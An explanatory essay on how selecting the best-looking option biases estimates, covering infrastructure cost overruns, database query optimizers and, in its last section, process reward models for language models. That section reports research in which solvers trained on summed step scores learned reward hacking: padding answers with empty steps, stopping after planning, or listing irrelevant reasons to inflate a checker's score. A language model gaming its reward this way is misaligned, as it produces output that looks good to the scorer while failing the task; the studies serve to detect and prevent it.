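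The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for the US Congress, publishes the *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). Its section *Correlation between Cost Elements* tells estimators never to ignore correlation and cites a default of 0.3 from a military and space agency handbook. The effect can be modest. In the guide's example of an aircraft's airframe, adding a correlation of 0.9 between related items moves the median cost only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion but raises the 80th percentile by $24 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the total.

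GAO also describes a method that doesn't require a correlation for every pair of items. The analyst lists each risk separately and links it to all the items it would affect. If the risk occurs in a simulated project, all those items become more expensive. The guide to measurement uncertainty treats its thermometer the same way.

### Where the shared errors come from

Prices are one common source of error across items. Between the Swedish plans of 2018 and 2022, construction costs rose by 15 per cent while general inflation was 7 per cent. An estimator who had applied general inflation to every item would have produced a total about 7 per cent too low, however many items there were. Eliasson's overrun figures exclude this error because they adjust for construction prices.

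A single estimating team can also make the same mistake in many items. If the team assumes a crew can lay 50 metres of pipe a day but it actually lays 40, every pipe-laying item will need 25 per cent more labour than planned.

Missing scope affects the total differently, because an item that isn't on the list has an estimate of zero. The original plan for the Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, left out safer crossings, new fences and better pavements, which the builders later added at substantial cost. One omission can also affect several items. In an example from GAO, an aircraft that needs a longer wing will probably need a larger engine too.

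Pressure to win approval can lower all the estimates at once. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the transport researcher Martin Wachs's interviews with American planners, engineers and economists. Many told Wachs that they had changed forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its predicted passenger numbers to please an elected official.

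### Why most overruns are positive

Prices and productivity can turn out better or worse than expected, so errors in them mainly widen the range of possible totals. Omitted work and pressure to win approval nearly always make the estimate too low. Researchers disagree about how much of the average overrun comes from deception, optimism, changes in scope or the selection of projects.

In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that deception was the best explanation. They reasoned that honest errors should average about zero and shrink as estimators gained experience, and the data showed neither. They rejected optimism as the main cause because a whole profession was unlikely to fool itself for 70 years. They also noted that promoters gain from low estimates and rarely suffer for them. They acknowledged that this was not final proof of lying. Wachs's interviews are more direct evidence, but they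 covered only a few projects.

Their later work gives psychology a larger role. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) name behavioural bias as the root cause of cost overruns. Eliasson takes this to mean that the main problem is optimism, where estimators honestly expect things to go well.

An estimate can also be too low because it leaves out unlikely problems. Suppose each of 100 items has a 90 per cent chance of costing £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of costing £3 million. Adding up the most likely costs gives £100 million, but the average total is £120 million. If the problems are independent, the standard deviation of the total is £6 million, so the project will almost certainly cost more than the £100 million estimate. Eliasson's data fit this explanation. The most common change in the Swedish estimates was close to zero, which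 suggests that early estimates reflected the most likely cost and not the average.

### Changes in scope and the choice of baseline

A project may also cost more because its design changed after the estimate. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, criticised the 2002 study's methods and conclusions. They objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build, when the design may still change, and preferred to measure them from the budget at the time of the construction contract. That budget is set later, so overruns measured from it are smaller on average.

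In their 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging a contractor. But they had wanted to know whether decision makers had accurate information when they approved a project, which can be judged only from the estimate available at that time. They had argued in 2002 that some later additions, such as safety measures, were predictable costs that promoters had left out to make projects look cheap.

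The reply is convincing on that question, but it doesn't show how much of an overrun was error. If a city sees a finished design and decides to pay for a second station, the first estimate may have been correct for the project it described. It is also hard to say when the real decision was made. Swedish projects pass three formal decision points, but the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the national plan. The average increase in Sweden is 4 per cent or well over 50 per cent, depending on which decision it is measured from.

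Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also argued that the 258 projects were not a representative sample and that 383 would have been needed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the required sample size hardly depends on the size of a large population, and that their main results were statistically significant. They had already said in 2002 that the sample was probably not representative. They expect real overruns to be larger, because managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their data. This is plausible, but statistical significance cannot confirm it, since a large sample can still be biased. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui continued the argument in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), where they attribute the case for optimism to flaws in the data and methods behind it.

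### How selection alone can produce overruns

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, argued that honest errors need not average zero among finished projects. They should average zero across all estimated projects, but governments mostly build the ones that looked good, which is the optimizer's curse again.

Suppose a ministry has estimates for many bridges like the one above, each of which would cost £100 million. The estimates average £100 million, with a spread of £13.7 million, and the ministry builds every bridge with an estimate below £100 million. The estimates for these bridges average £89.1 million, so the bridges overrun by an average of £10.9 million, or 12 per cent. The ministry overestimated the other bridges by the same average amount, but it doesn't discover this because it never builds them.

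In Eliasson and Fosgerau's general model, a project has a true payoff X and a forecast payoff Y, which depends on X and random noise. The forecasts are unbiased, so Y − X averages zero over all candidates. A project goes ahead if

g(Y − c, δ) > 0,

where c is the payoff the government requires and δ stands for all other influences on the decision, such as local politics. The function g increases with Y − c, so a better forecast always helps.

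The government approves a project with a given X and δ only if the noise is above some minimum. Raising c raises this minimum, and with it the average error of the approved projects. If c is so low that every project goes ahead, the average error is zero. If c is high enough that the government rejects some projects, the average error must therefore be positive. The proof doesn't require normally distributed errors, and it requires only that the forecast have some influence on the decision. If the ministry chose half of its bridges for political reasons, ignoring the estimates, the average overrun would fall to about £5.5 million.

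The model makes several predictions:

- Stricter selection produces larger overruns. If the ministry builds only bridges with estimates below £90 million, the average overrun rises to £18 million.
- If the noise is simply added to the true payoff, projects with lower true payoffs have larger average errors, because they needed more luck to be approved.
- If the forecast rises with the true payoff, the chosen projects are still better on average than projects picked at random.

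Researchers could test the second prediction using only finished projects. But promoters who exaggerate most when a project is weak would produce the same pattern, so the test could not easily distinguish selection from deception.

Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect with 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and chose the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a spread of 30 per cent produced an average overrun of about 15 per cent, and a spread of 50 per cent produced about 30 per cent. When they enlarged the pool and chose only a tenth of the projects, a spread of 40 per cent produced an average overrun of almost 40 per cent. Selection could therefore produce overruns as large as those in the 2002 study, but only if early estimates are very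 noisy or competition is strong.

The effect of selection also depends on how much the items within a project share errors. If the items in the ministry's bridges had independent errors, the spread of each total would be only £3 million and the average overrun £2.4 million. Errors that all the bridges share, such as a wrong steel price, wouldn't change which ones looked cheapest. The largest effect comes from errors that many items in one project share but other projects don't, such as a misjudgement of the ground under one bridge.

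Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs but argue that an average overrun cannot prove it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018) reject explanations based on random error and stress that a few projects have extremely large overruns. But the selection model allows for extreme errors, so these overruns don't refute it. Selection could also explain why experience hasn't reduced overruns, since unbiased estimators have no average error to correct and could reduce overruns only by making their estimates less noisy.

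The Swedish figures fit a combination of early selection and later corrections. The projects entered the plan on rough estimates, which rose as engineers learned more, and the final estimates were nearly right. Early optimism or deception by outside promoters would produce much the same figures. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, argues that the agency has little reason to understate costs, because its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. Other parties can raise the actual cost; for example, a town whose cooperation is essential can demand expensive additions once the project is unlikely to be cancelled.

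### Correcting the total instead of the items

*Reference class forecasting* corrects a project's total using the results of similar projects. The *Practical report on the Reference Class Forecasting*, from Brazil's federal audit court (TCU), divides the method into three steps. The planner chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and uses it to adjust the new estimate.

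Suppose a road and a railway each have an estimated cost of £100 million. Using the average overruns from the 2002 study, the planner would raise the estimate to £120 million for the road and £145 million for the railway. If overruns are normally distributed, she would need about £145 million for the road and £177 million for the railway to have an 80 per cent chance of staying within each budget. She doesn't need to know the correlations between items, because the past totals already include their effects, along with the usual amounts of missing scope, optimism and deception. Like the baker's trials with her suppliers, this method measures errors from actual outcomes.

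The correction can improve the choice between classes. If the railway would bring benefits of £160 million and the road £150 million, the railway looks better on the original estimates. After the adjustment, the road returns £1.25 for every pound spent and the railway only £1.10. But adding the same percentage to every road's estimated cost leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't help the planner find the roads whose costs are most underestimated.

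Selection can also undo part of the correction. Suppose the ministry adds £10.9 million, its past average overrun, to every bridge estimate but keeps its limit of £100 million. It now builds only bridges with original estimates below £89.1 million, and those estimates average £81.3 million. These bridges still overrun their corrected estimates by £7.8 million on average. If the ministry instead applied the £100 million limit to the original estimates and then added £10.9 million to the budgets of the chosen bridges, those budgets would be right on average.

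The average overrun is also a poor guide to individual projects when a few have very large overruns. Early Swedish estimates rose by almost 60 per cent on average, but three quarters of them rose by less than 50 per cent. Adding 60 per cent to every early estimate would give most projects too much money, and Eliasson notes that managers have little reason to look for savings while they are within budget.

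The British government made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. According to Eliasson, Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that it reduced cost overruns there. Smaller overruns mean that budgets became more accurate, which is useful, but a government can achieve this by raising its budgets, without building anything more cheaply or choosing better projects.

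Eliasson also cites Norwegian studies in which outside experts checked the first estimates and overruns fell sharply. A separate team can catch errors that the original team repeated across many items, and can correct one project without changing the others. To improve the choice of projects, Eliasson recommends investigating more projects than the government can build and cancelling the weaker ones as better estimates arrive. Sweden's planning process already allows this, but a revision of the national plan usually removes only a few projects, and often none.

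## Database query plans chosen by estimated cost

A database chooses among possible plans for each query by their estimated cost. Researchers can also run the plans it rejected and time them, whereas a ministry never finds out what the bridges it rejected would have cost.

A database stores information in tables. A vehicle registry might have one table of cars, another of owners and another of insurance policies. To answer a question, or *query*, about the owners of red Honda Accords, the database filters the cars and then matches each remaining car to a row in the table of owners. This matching is called a *join*. When a query needs several joins, their order doesn't affect the answer, but it can make the work take thousands of times longer.

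A program called the *query optimizer* searches through possible orders and methods of joining tables. Each plan's components are its operations. The optimizer estimates the cost of each operation, adds up the estimates, and selects the plan with the lowest total. In PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, the cost of an operation is a weighted sum of the disk pages it reads and the data it processes in memory, as Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015) explain in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* As with construction projects, optimism is the actual cost minus the estimated cost, and the search favours plans whose costs are underestimated.

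The cost of an operation depends mostly on how many rows it processes. The optimizer must estimate that number before the query runs, using stored statistics such as the number of different values in each column.

### How one wrong row count spreads

Suppose the registry lists 1,000,000 cars, of which one in 10 is a Honda and one in 100 is an Accord. If the optimizer has no statistics on make and model together, it treats the two columns as unrelated (the *independence assumption*) and multiplies the fractions. Its estimate of Honda Accords is then 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 of the registry, or 1,000 cars. But every Accord is a Honda, so the correct number is 10,000. The fractions come from an example in Markl, Megiddo and colleagues (2005), *Consistently Estimating the Selectivity of Conjuncts of Predicates*.

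The database now has to join these cars to three other tables: owners, insurance policies and inspections. For each join, it can look up the matching rows one car at a time, which costs 2 units per car, or read the entire other table, which costs about 10,000 units.

| Plan | Estimated cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each car in all three tables | 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 | 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 |
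| Read all three tables | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The optimizer chooses the lookups, which cost ten times the estimate and twice as much as the other plan. The estimates for all three joins use the same wrong row count, so each is 18,000 units too low. With ten such joins, the estimated total would be 180,000 units too low. The error doesn't cancel when the optimizer compares the plans, because it lowers the estimated cost of lookups but not of reading whole tables.

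Later joins can also add their own errors. The optimizer estimates the size of a join by multiplying fractions, so errors multiply too. If each of six joins mistakenly halves the estimate, the final estimate is 64 times too low. On a logarithmic scale, this constant bias per join adds up like the baker's bias of £20 per market day.

### Estimates from five databases

Leis and colleagues tested PostgreSQL, HyPer and three commercial databases, labelled A, B and C. They loaded a 21-table copy of the Internet Movie Database into each system and wrote 113 queries with between 3 and 16 joins. A typical query asked for the ratings and release dates of all films made by American companies. They wanted real data because programs that generate test data usually make columns unrelated, as optimizers assume. In real data, for example, actors born in Paris are more likely to appear in French films.

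The researchers collected each system's row estimates for the intermediate results of every query, and then counted the actual rows. For filters on a single table, the median estimate was almost exactly right in all five systems. Joins were much harder. The table shows how often an estimate was wrong by a factor of 10 or more:

| Number of joins | PostgreSQL | System A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
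| 2 | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% |

System A had the best estimates of the five, but errors by a factor of 1,000 or more were routine in every system.

All five systems tended to underestimate the size of the results of queries with several joins. System B often predicted a single row after more than two joins. System A's median estimates were much closer to the truth. Leis and colleagues suspect that it raises its estimates as the number of joins grows, to allow for correlations it can't measure. Cost analysts do something similar when they assume a default correlation of 0.2 between construction items.

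To find out how much these errors mattered, the researchers gave each system's estimates to PostgreSQL and ran the plans it chose. They compared the running times with those of the plans PostgreSQL chose when it had the true row counts:

| Source of estimates | Less than 2 times as long | 2 to 10 times | 10 to 100 times | Over 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 65% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
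| System A | 78% | 14% | 1% | 7% |
| System B | 54% | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| System C | 75% | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| HyPer | 67% | 19% | 8% | 6% |

Most plans were reasonable, but every system's estimates led to a few that took so long that the researchers had to stop them.

Errors in the formula that turns row counts into costs mattered much less than errors in the row counts. PostgreSQL's formula is more than 4,000 lines of code. When Leis and colleagues replaced it with a simple one that only counts rows, and supplied the true row counts, queries ran 34 per cent faster on average than with the original formula. Guy Lohman, who spent his career on query optimization at IBM, estimated that a cost formula might be wrong by at most 30 per cent for a given row count, while the row count could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

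### Why many plans were still acceptable

Most of the worst plans used a *nested-loop join*, which compares every row of one input with every row of the other. This takes little work if one input has a single row, but 10,000 times as much if that input really has 10,000 rows. The usual alternative is a *hash join*, which arranges one input in a lookup table so that the database reads each input only once. PostgreSQL would choose a nested loop with an estimated cost of 1,000,000 over a hash join with an estimated cost of 1,000,001, risking a far slower query for a tiny possible saving.

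When Leis and colleagues turned off nested loops that didn't use an index, every query finished and none became slower. They then let the database enlarge a hash join's lookup table during the run if more rows arrived than predicted. With both changes, fewer than 4 per cent of queries took more than twice as long as they did with the true row counts, though the estimates were as bad as before.

The database also had few *indexes*, which are structures for finding particular rows without reading a whole table. Only the columns that identify each row had one. Most plans therefore had to read the large tables in full, so their running times differed less. All the data fitted in memory, where using index lookups instead of a hash join made a join at most five times slower. The row estimates were usually good enough to rule out disastrous join orders, such as joining two large tables with almost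 no filtering.

The researchers then added indexes on the columns that refer to other tables. Queries generally became faster, but 40 per cent now took at least twice as long as they would have with the true row counts. The new indexes made some very fast plans possible, but the optimizer often missed these plans because its estimates were wrong. Lee, Dutt and colleagues later studied Microsoft's SQL Server with more complicated queries and also found that wrong estimates did more harm when more indexes were available.

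A few bad plans can take up much of a database's time. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019) found that most of the 113 film queries ran about as fast as they would with perfect estimates, but 20 bad plans doubled the total running time. The paper therefore considers replanning during a query instead of trying to improve every estimate in advance.

### Ten years later

*Still Asking*, a retrospective by Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025), describes a decade of renewed research on the problem. Many researchers have trained machine-learning models to predict row counts or choose plans. These models often give better estimates on standard tests, but they can take substantial resources to train, adapt slowly when the data change, and behave unpredictably. Microsoft reported only limited gains from one such method in production. Few companies have adopted these models,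 partly because users complain when queries become slower but rarely notice when they become faster.

Some databases can now recover from wrong estimates while a query is running, by reordering certain joins or by changing how they distribute data between computers after counting the rows. These methods replace an estimate with an observation, but they can change only part of the plan.

The retrospective also qualifies two of the 2015 results. A data-handling mistake made the original figures on the benefit of a wider search wrong. The corrected figures still show that searching more join orders produces better plans, but better row estimates help much more. Whether optimizers overestimate or underestimate row counts also depends on the queries. On SQLStorm, a newer and larger set of queries written by language models, optimizers tend to overestimate row counts as the number of joins grows.

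Like the baker's common error, an overestimate that affects all row counts equally may leave the order of the plans unchanged. But if the row counts are correct for one plan and ten times too high for the others, the optimizer may choose the first plan even when another would run faster.

In *The Case for Cardinality Lower Bounds*, Stoian, Camacho-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested recent versions of PostgreSQL, DuckDB and Microsoft's Fabric Data Warehouse on two sets of queries. All three systems underestimated most result sizes.

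### When better statistics lead to worse plans

A database can avoid assuming that related columns are independent by collecting joint statistics on them. It can't do this for every combination, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns, so it assumes independence for the rest. Markl and colleagues showed that this mixture can bias the search towards the plans the database has the least information about. They called the problem "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance" and published a journal version of their paper in 2007.

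Suppose somebody searches the registry for hybrid cars that belong to companies and are registered in the capital. Each condition holds for 100,000 of the million cars. The optimizer can begin with either of two pairs of conditions and then check the third on the cars that remain. Under the independence assumption, it estimates that each pair will leave 10,000 cars.

| First two conditions | Estimate with no joint statistics | Estimate after measuring the first pair | Actual number of cars |
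|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, in the capital | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Hybrid, company-owned | 10,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |

Before the measurement, the two plans look equally good, so the optimizer has an even chance of choosing the better one. The new statistic is accurate, but it removes an underestimate from the cost of only the better plan. Like the baker who gave most of her days to an overestimated supplier, the optimizer then always chooses the worse plan, because its cost is still greatly underestimated.

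Measuring the second pair didn't necessarily solve the problem in DB2, IBM's database. Different combinations of joint statistics can give different estimates for the same result, so DB2 kept its estimates consistent by recording which statistic it had used first and ignoring others that partly overlapped with it. It could use the measured figure for hybrids in the capital and still assume that company ownership was independent of being a hybrid.

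Markl and colleagues proposed using all the available statistics together. Their method finds the row counts that agree with every measurement and are otherwise as close to independence as possible, a principle known as *maximum entropy*. If the registry has measured both pairs, at 50,000 and 60,000 cars, the method estimates that 50,000 × 60,000/100,000 = 30,000 cars meet all three conditions.

The researchers tested maximum entropy on 200 queries from a real vehicle registry, each asking for cars of a certain make, model and colour. The median error was 788 cars when the database treated all three as independent, and 42 when it had measured make and model together. Measuring all three pairs didn't help DB2's usual method, which then had a median error of 43. Maximum entropy reduced that to 6. When the researchers ran the full queries, nine were at least ten times faster with maximum entropy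 than with DB2's usual method, while 92 gained little or nothing.

Maximum entropy removes the bias that comes from ignoring statistics the database already has. But it assumes independence for any pair that nobody has measured, so if the registry had measured only the first pair in the table, the optimizer would still choose the worse plan. The calculation also grows exponentially with the number of conditions, and took more than a second for queries with over ten conditions unless the researchers could first split the problem into smaller ones. Leis and colleagues say that the computation time and the difficulty of applying the method to joins have limited its use.

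A database can run into the same problem by learning from its own queries. IBM's LEO project used the actual row counts from each query to correct its estimates. Plans the database had already run then had realistic costs, while untried plans kept their low estimates and so looked better. Leis and colleagues suspect that many machine-learning optimizers have a similar weakness.

One possible correction is to adjust the estimates for unmeasured pairs by the average error found in measured ones. In the example, the first pair matched five times as many cars as it would if its columns were independent. Multiplying the second estimate by five as well would give 50,000, and neither plan would have an advantage. But database administrators probably measure the columns they already think are related, so an average from measured pairs could be too high for the others.

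### Planning with guaranteed upper bounds

A *pessimistic estimator* gives the optimizer an upper limit on the number of rows. For two conditions on the same table, the simplest limit is the smaller of the two separate counts. The registry has 100,000 Hondas and 10,000 Accords, so at most 10,000 cars can be both. This limit is exactly right, whereas assuming independence gave 1,000. If one car in ten is red and colour is unrelated to make, the limit for red Hondas is 100,000, which is ten times too high.

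Limits for joins use the number of times each value occurs. In a small example from Stoian and colleagues, two tables share three values. These could be three cars, with 2, 1 and 1 rows in a table of accidents and 2, 3 and 1 rows in a table of insurance claims. The join pairs every accident with every claim for the same car, so it has

2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 8 rows.

Suppose the database has stored these counts without recording which car each belongs to. The join is largest if the car with the most accidents also has the most claims, and so on down the list. This gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 rows. The join can't have more than 9 rows, however strongly accidents and claims are correlated.

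Full lists of counts can take up a lot of space, so *LpBound* (Zhang, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) stores about eleven summaries of each list instead. One is the square root of the sum of the squared counts, which is √6 for the accidents and √14 for the claims. The join can't have more rows than the product of these two numbers, about 9.2. Earlier methods used only the size of each table and its highest count, which gives a limit of 12. *LpBound* solves a small optimization problem to find the lowest limit its summaries imply.

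These limits protect the optimizer from plans whose estimated costs are low only because their row counts are underestimated. If the cost formula is accurate and costs rise with the number of rows, the chosen plan can't cost more than its own limit, which is no higher than the limit of the truly best plan. So if the best plan costs 30,000 units and has a limit of 50,000, the chosen plan costs at most 50,000. The possible loss is therefore at most the gap between the best plan's cost and its limit, regardless of errors in other plans.

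Pessimistic estimates also make the optimizer favor well-measured plans over poorly measured ones. In the search for hybrids, the measured pair has a limit of 50,000 cars and the unmeasured pair a limit of 100,000, so the optimizer correctly chooses the measured pair. But it would still choose the measured pair if only 2,000 hybrids belonged to companies, and would miss a much faster plan.

Zhang and colleagues tested both effects by giving LpBound's limits to PostgreSQL. On three sets of queries, the total running time was similar to or lower than the time with the true row counts. In one case, a commercial database's estimates led to a plan more than 3,000 times slower than plans based on other methods. For film queries that ran quickly, however, ordinary estimates often led to faster plans than LpBound's. LpBound's advantage came from the slowest queries, which account for most of the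 total time.

LpBound also takes only about half a millisecond to calculate the limit for each intermediate result. It needs a few megabytes of statistics, which took less than a minute to compute for each set of queries. Its main weakness is that the limits become looser as a query joins more tables. They can be far too high when one table is much larger than the others and most of its rows have no match. LpBound also can't yet handle some kinds of query, such as nested queries.

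Upper limits can also be used only to cap ordinary estimates. This corrects overestimates but not underestimates, which Stoian and colleagues consider more harmful. They therefore calculate *lower* limits and raise any estimate that falls below them. In the accident example, the smallest possible join pairs the highest counts in one table with the lowest in the other, which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7 rows.

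In tests on Fabric, their method corrected 23.6 per cent of underestimates. One query ran 20.1 times faster and another 3.2 times faster, while many didn't speed up at all. Fabric also uses row estimates to set how much computing power a query gets, and these gains came from giving the queries more processors. In normal operation, about one in 10,000 query stages received less than a seventieth of the processing power it needed. The method works only when all the joins in a query use the same key, such as a user's number, which was true of 89 of the 146 test queries. To handle large tables, the researchers also had to replace some of the guaranteed limits with ones that hold with 99 per cent confidence.

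## Scoring a language model's reasoning step by step

A language model can solve a maths problem in three written steps or three hundred. If a program adds up a score for every step, a long, incorrect solution can score higher than a correct one. By contrast, a query optimizer can change the order of the joins in a query, but it can't make a plan look better by adding unnecessary joins.

A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a solution, based on the question and the steps so far. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines it as a function that turns a solution with k steps into k numbers between 0 and 1. Here, the process reward model is called the *scorer*, and the model that writes the solutions is called the *solver*. Each step is a component, and the steps' combined score is the estimated plan value.

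A search program can use the scorer to pick the best of several solutions. Developers can also use it for reinforcement learning, in which the solver writes many solutions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods select for high-scoring solutions, and training does so many times with the same scorer.

Some scorers learn from people's judgements of whether each step is correct, and others learn from automatic labels. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This rule is generous, because a poor step that leaves a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt still gets a "correct" label 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83 per cent of the time.

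### Five ways to combine the scores

Suppose a scorer rates two solutions to the same problem:

- Solution A has three steps, with scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.
- Solution B has six steps, with scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.95.

| Method | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.55 | 5.34 | B |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.89 | B |
| Product | 0.61 | 0.42 | A |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
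| Last step | 0.80 | 0.95 | B |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Solution B has one step with a 50% chance of being correct, so the whole solution has at most a 50% chance, however good the other steps are.

The best way to combine step scores depends on what they estimate. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends the product or the minimum when each score estimates whether one step is correct. If each score instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. Consistent with this, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score worked poorly for scorers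 trained on human labels and much better for those trained on automatic ones.

In tests reported in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the average did slightly better than the minimum. The researchers still chose the minimum as their default because a single error invalidates a proof. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which scores the steps of data-analysis agents, describes the sum and the mean as the typical choices.

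The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of its probability of being correct. Adding these logarithms ranks solutions in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. An extra step can't raise the total, since the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The problem with an ordinary sum is therefore that its terms are positive, so every extra step raises the total.

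### Why extra steps pay

A sentence that restates the question contributes nothing to a solution, so its true value is zero. But a scorer trained to detect mistakes may rate it highly because it contains none. Even a score of 0.2 per sentence would reward padding, since fifty such sentences would raise the sum for solution A from 2.55 to 12.55. If the scorer's errors on filler were instead independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, fifty different sentences would add zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

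Repetition can also turn one lucky error into a shared error. Suppose the solver tries ten filler sentences whose errors are independent, average zero and have a spread of 0.2. The highest-scoring sentence gets about 0.31 on average. If the scorer gives that sentence the same score each time, fifty copies add about 15 to the total. The baker made a similar mistake when she gave all 25 days to the supplier she overestimated most, but her number of days was fixed, while the solver can keep adding sentences until it reaches the maximum length of its answer.

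Padding affects other ways of combining the scores differently. If the solver adds ten filler steps to solution A, each scoring 0.98, the average rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the product falls from 0.61 to 0.50, and the minimum stays at 0.80. Padding can never raise the average above the highest step score.

### Training on summed scores

Gao and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens in practice when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems. The reward was a bonus for a correct final answer plus the sum of the step scores. In their main settings, a correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1 point, so six extra steps scoring 0.98 each added more to the reward than a correct answer did.

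The solver began to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one example, where it had to find a term of a number sequence, it started with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji but still scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the total reward reached 146.

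Gao and colleagues then limited the total in two ways. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scoring 0.98 earns nothing and a step scoring 0.2 loses 0.7. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When these differences are added up, all the scores cancel except the first, so extra steps can't increase the total. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems:

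| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy later fell sharply. The two limits prevented this drop, but together they improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step was not enough, because filler that scores more than the penalty still raises the total.

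Cheng, Qiao and colleagues compared summing step scores with taking their minimum in *Stop Summation* (April 2025). They trained a scorer on PRM800K, a public collection of human judgements of individual steps, and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. In the sum form, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In the minimum form, every step up to the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get none.

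With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, compared with 39.5 before training. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The benchmarks were MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23, and the average results were as follows:

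| Solver | Before training | Correct answers only | Step scores only, minimum | Step scores and some correct answers, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five results they list average 48.3. The combined method's much higher 53.3 depends mostly on AMC23, a 40-problem test on which it solved nine more. They also reported the best saved version from each training run, which somewhat inflates all the trained results. These issues don't affect the main finding, since the difference between a stable run and a collapsed one is far larger.

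The collapse came from the solver learning to stop after planning, not from padding. In one training example, the solver wrote three steps about how to approach a problem, then six steps of a solution that went wrong. This scorer could give negative scores. The three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, while the six solution steps added up to −0.17, so the solver would have scored more by stopping after the plan. This is a group error. Planning steps may be correct, but adding up the scores counts them as if they were worth as much as solving the problem.

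Later work reports similar behaviour. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a solver rewarded for individual steps learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so the researchers penalized sentences that resembled earlier ones. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) warns that a solver can split one large step into many small ones to collect more reward.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured padding on a task where a program could calculate the true quality of every answer. Their solver had to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. One flawed checker rewarded explanations for including enough reasons but did not penalise irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the checker's score had reached 0.94, while true quality had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Some explanations cited eight features when only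 three mattered. A checker with random errors weakened the training but didn't lead to padding. These results support the distinction between errors that average out and errors a solver can exploit repeatedly, although the task was not mathematical and did not involve adding up step scores.

### What the minimum gives up

Using the minimum keeps one kind of shared bias from changing the ranking of solutions. If a scorer overrates every step by 0.05, every solution's minimum rises by 0.05. In a sum, the same bias adds 0.30 to solution B and 0.15 to solution A.

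But the minimum is more sensitive to independent errors, which mostly cancel in a sum. Suppose every step in a correct solution should score 0.90 and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest score averages about 0.82 for a solution with ten steps and 0.80 for one with thirty. Long correct solutions therefore tend to score lower than short ones. The minimum also ignores every score except the lowest, so a solution with one bad step gets the same value as a solution with five equally bad ones.

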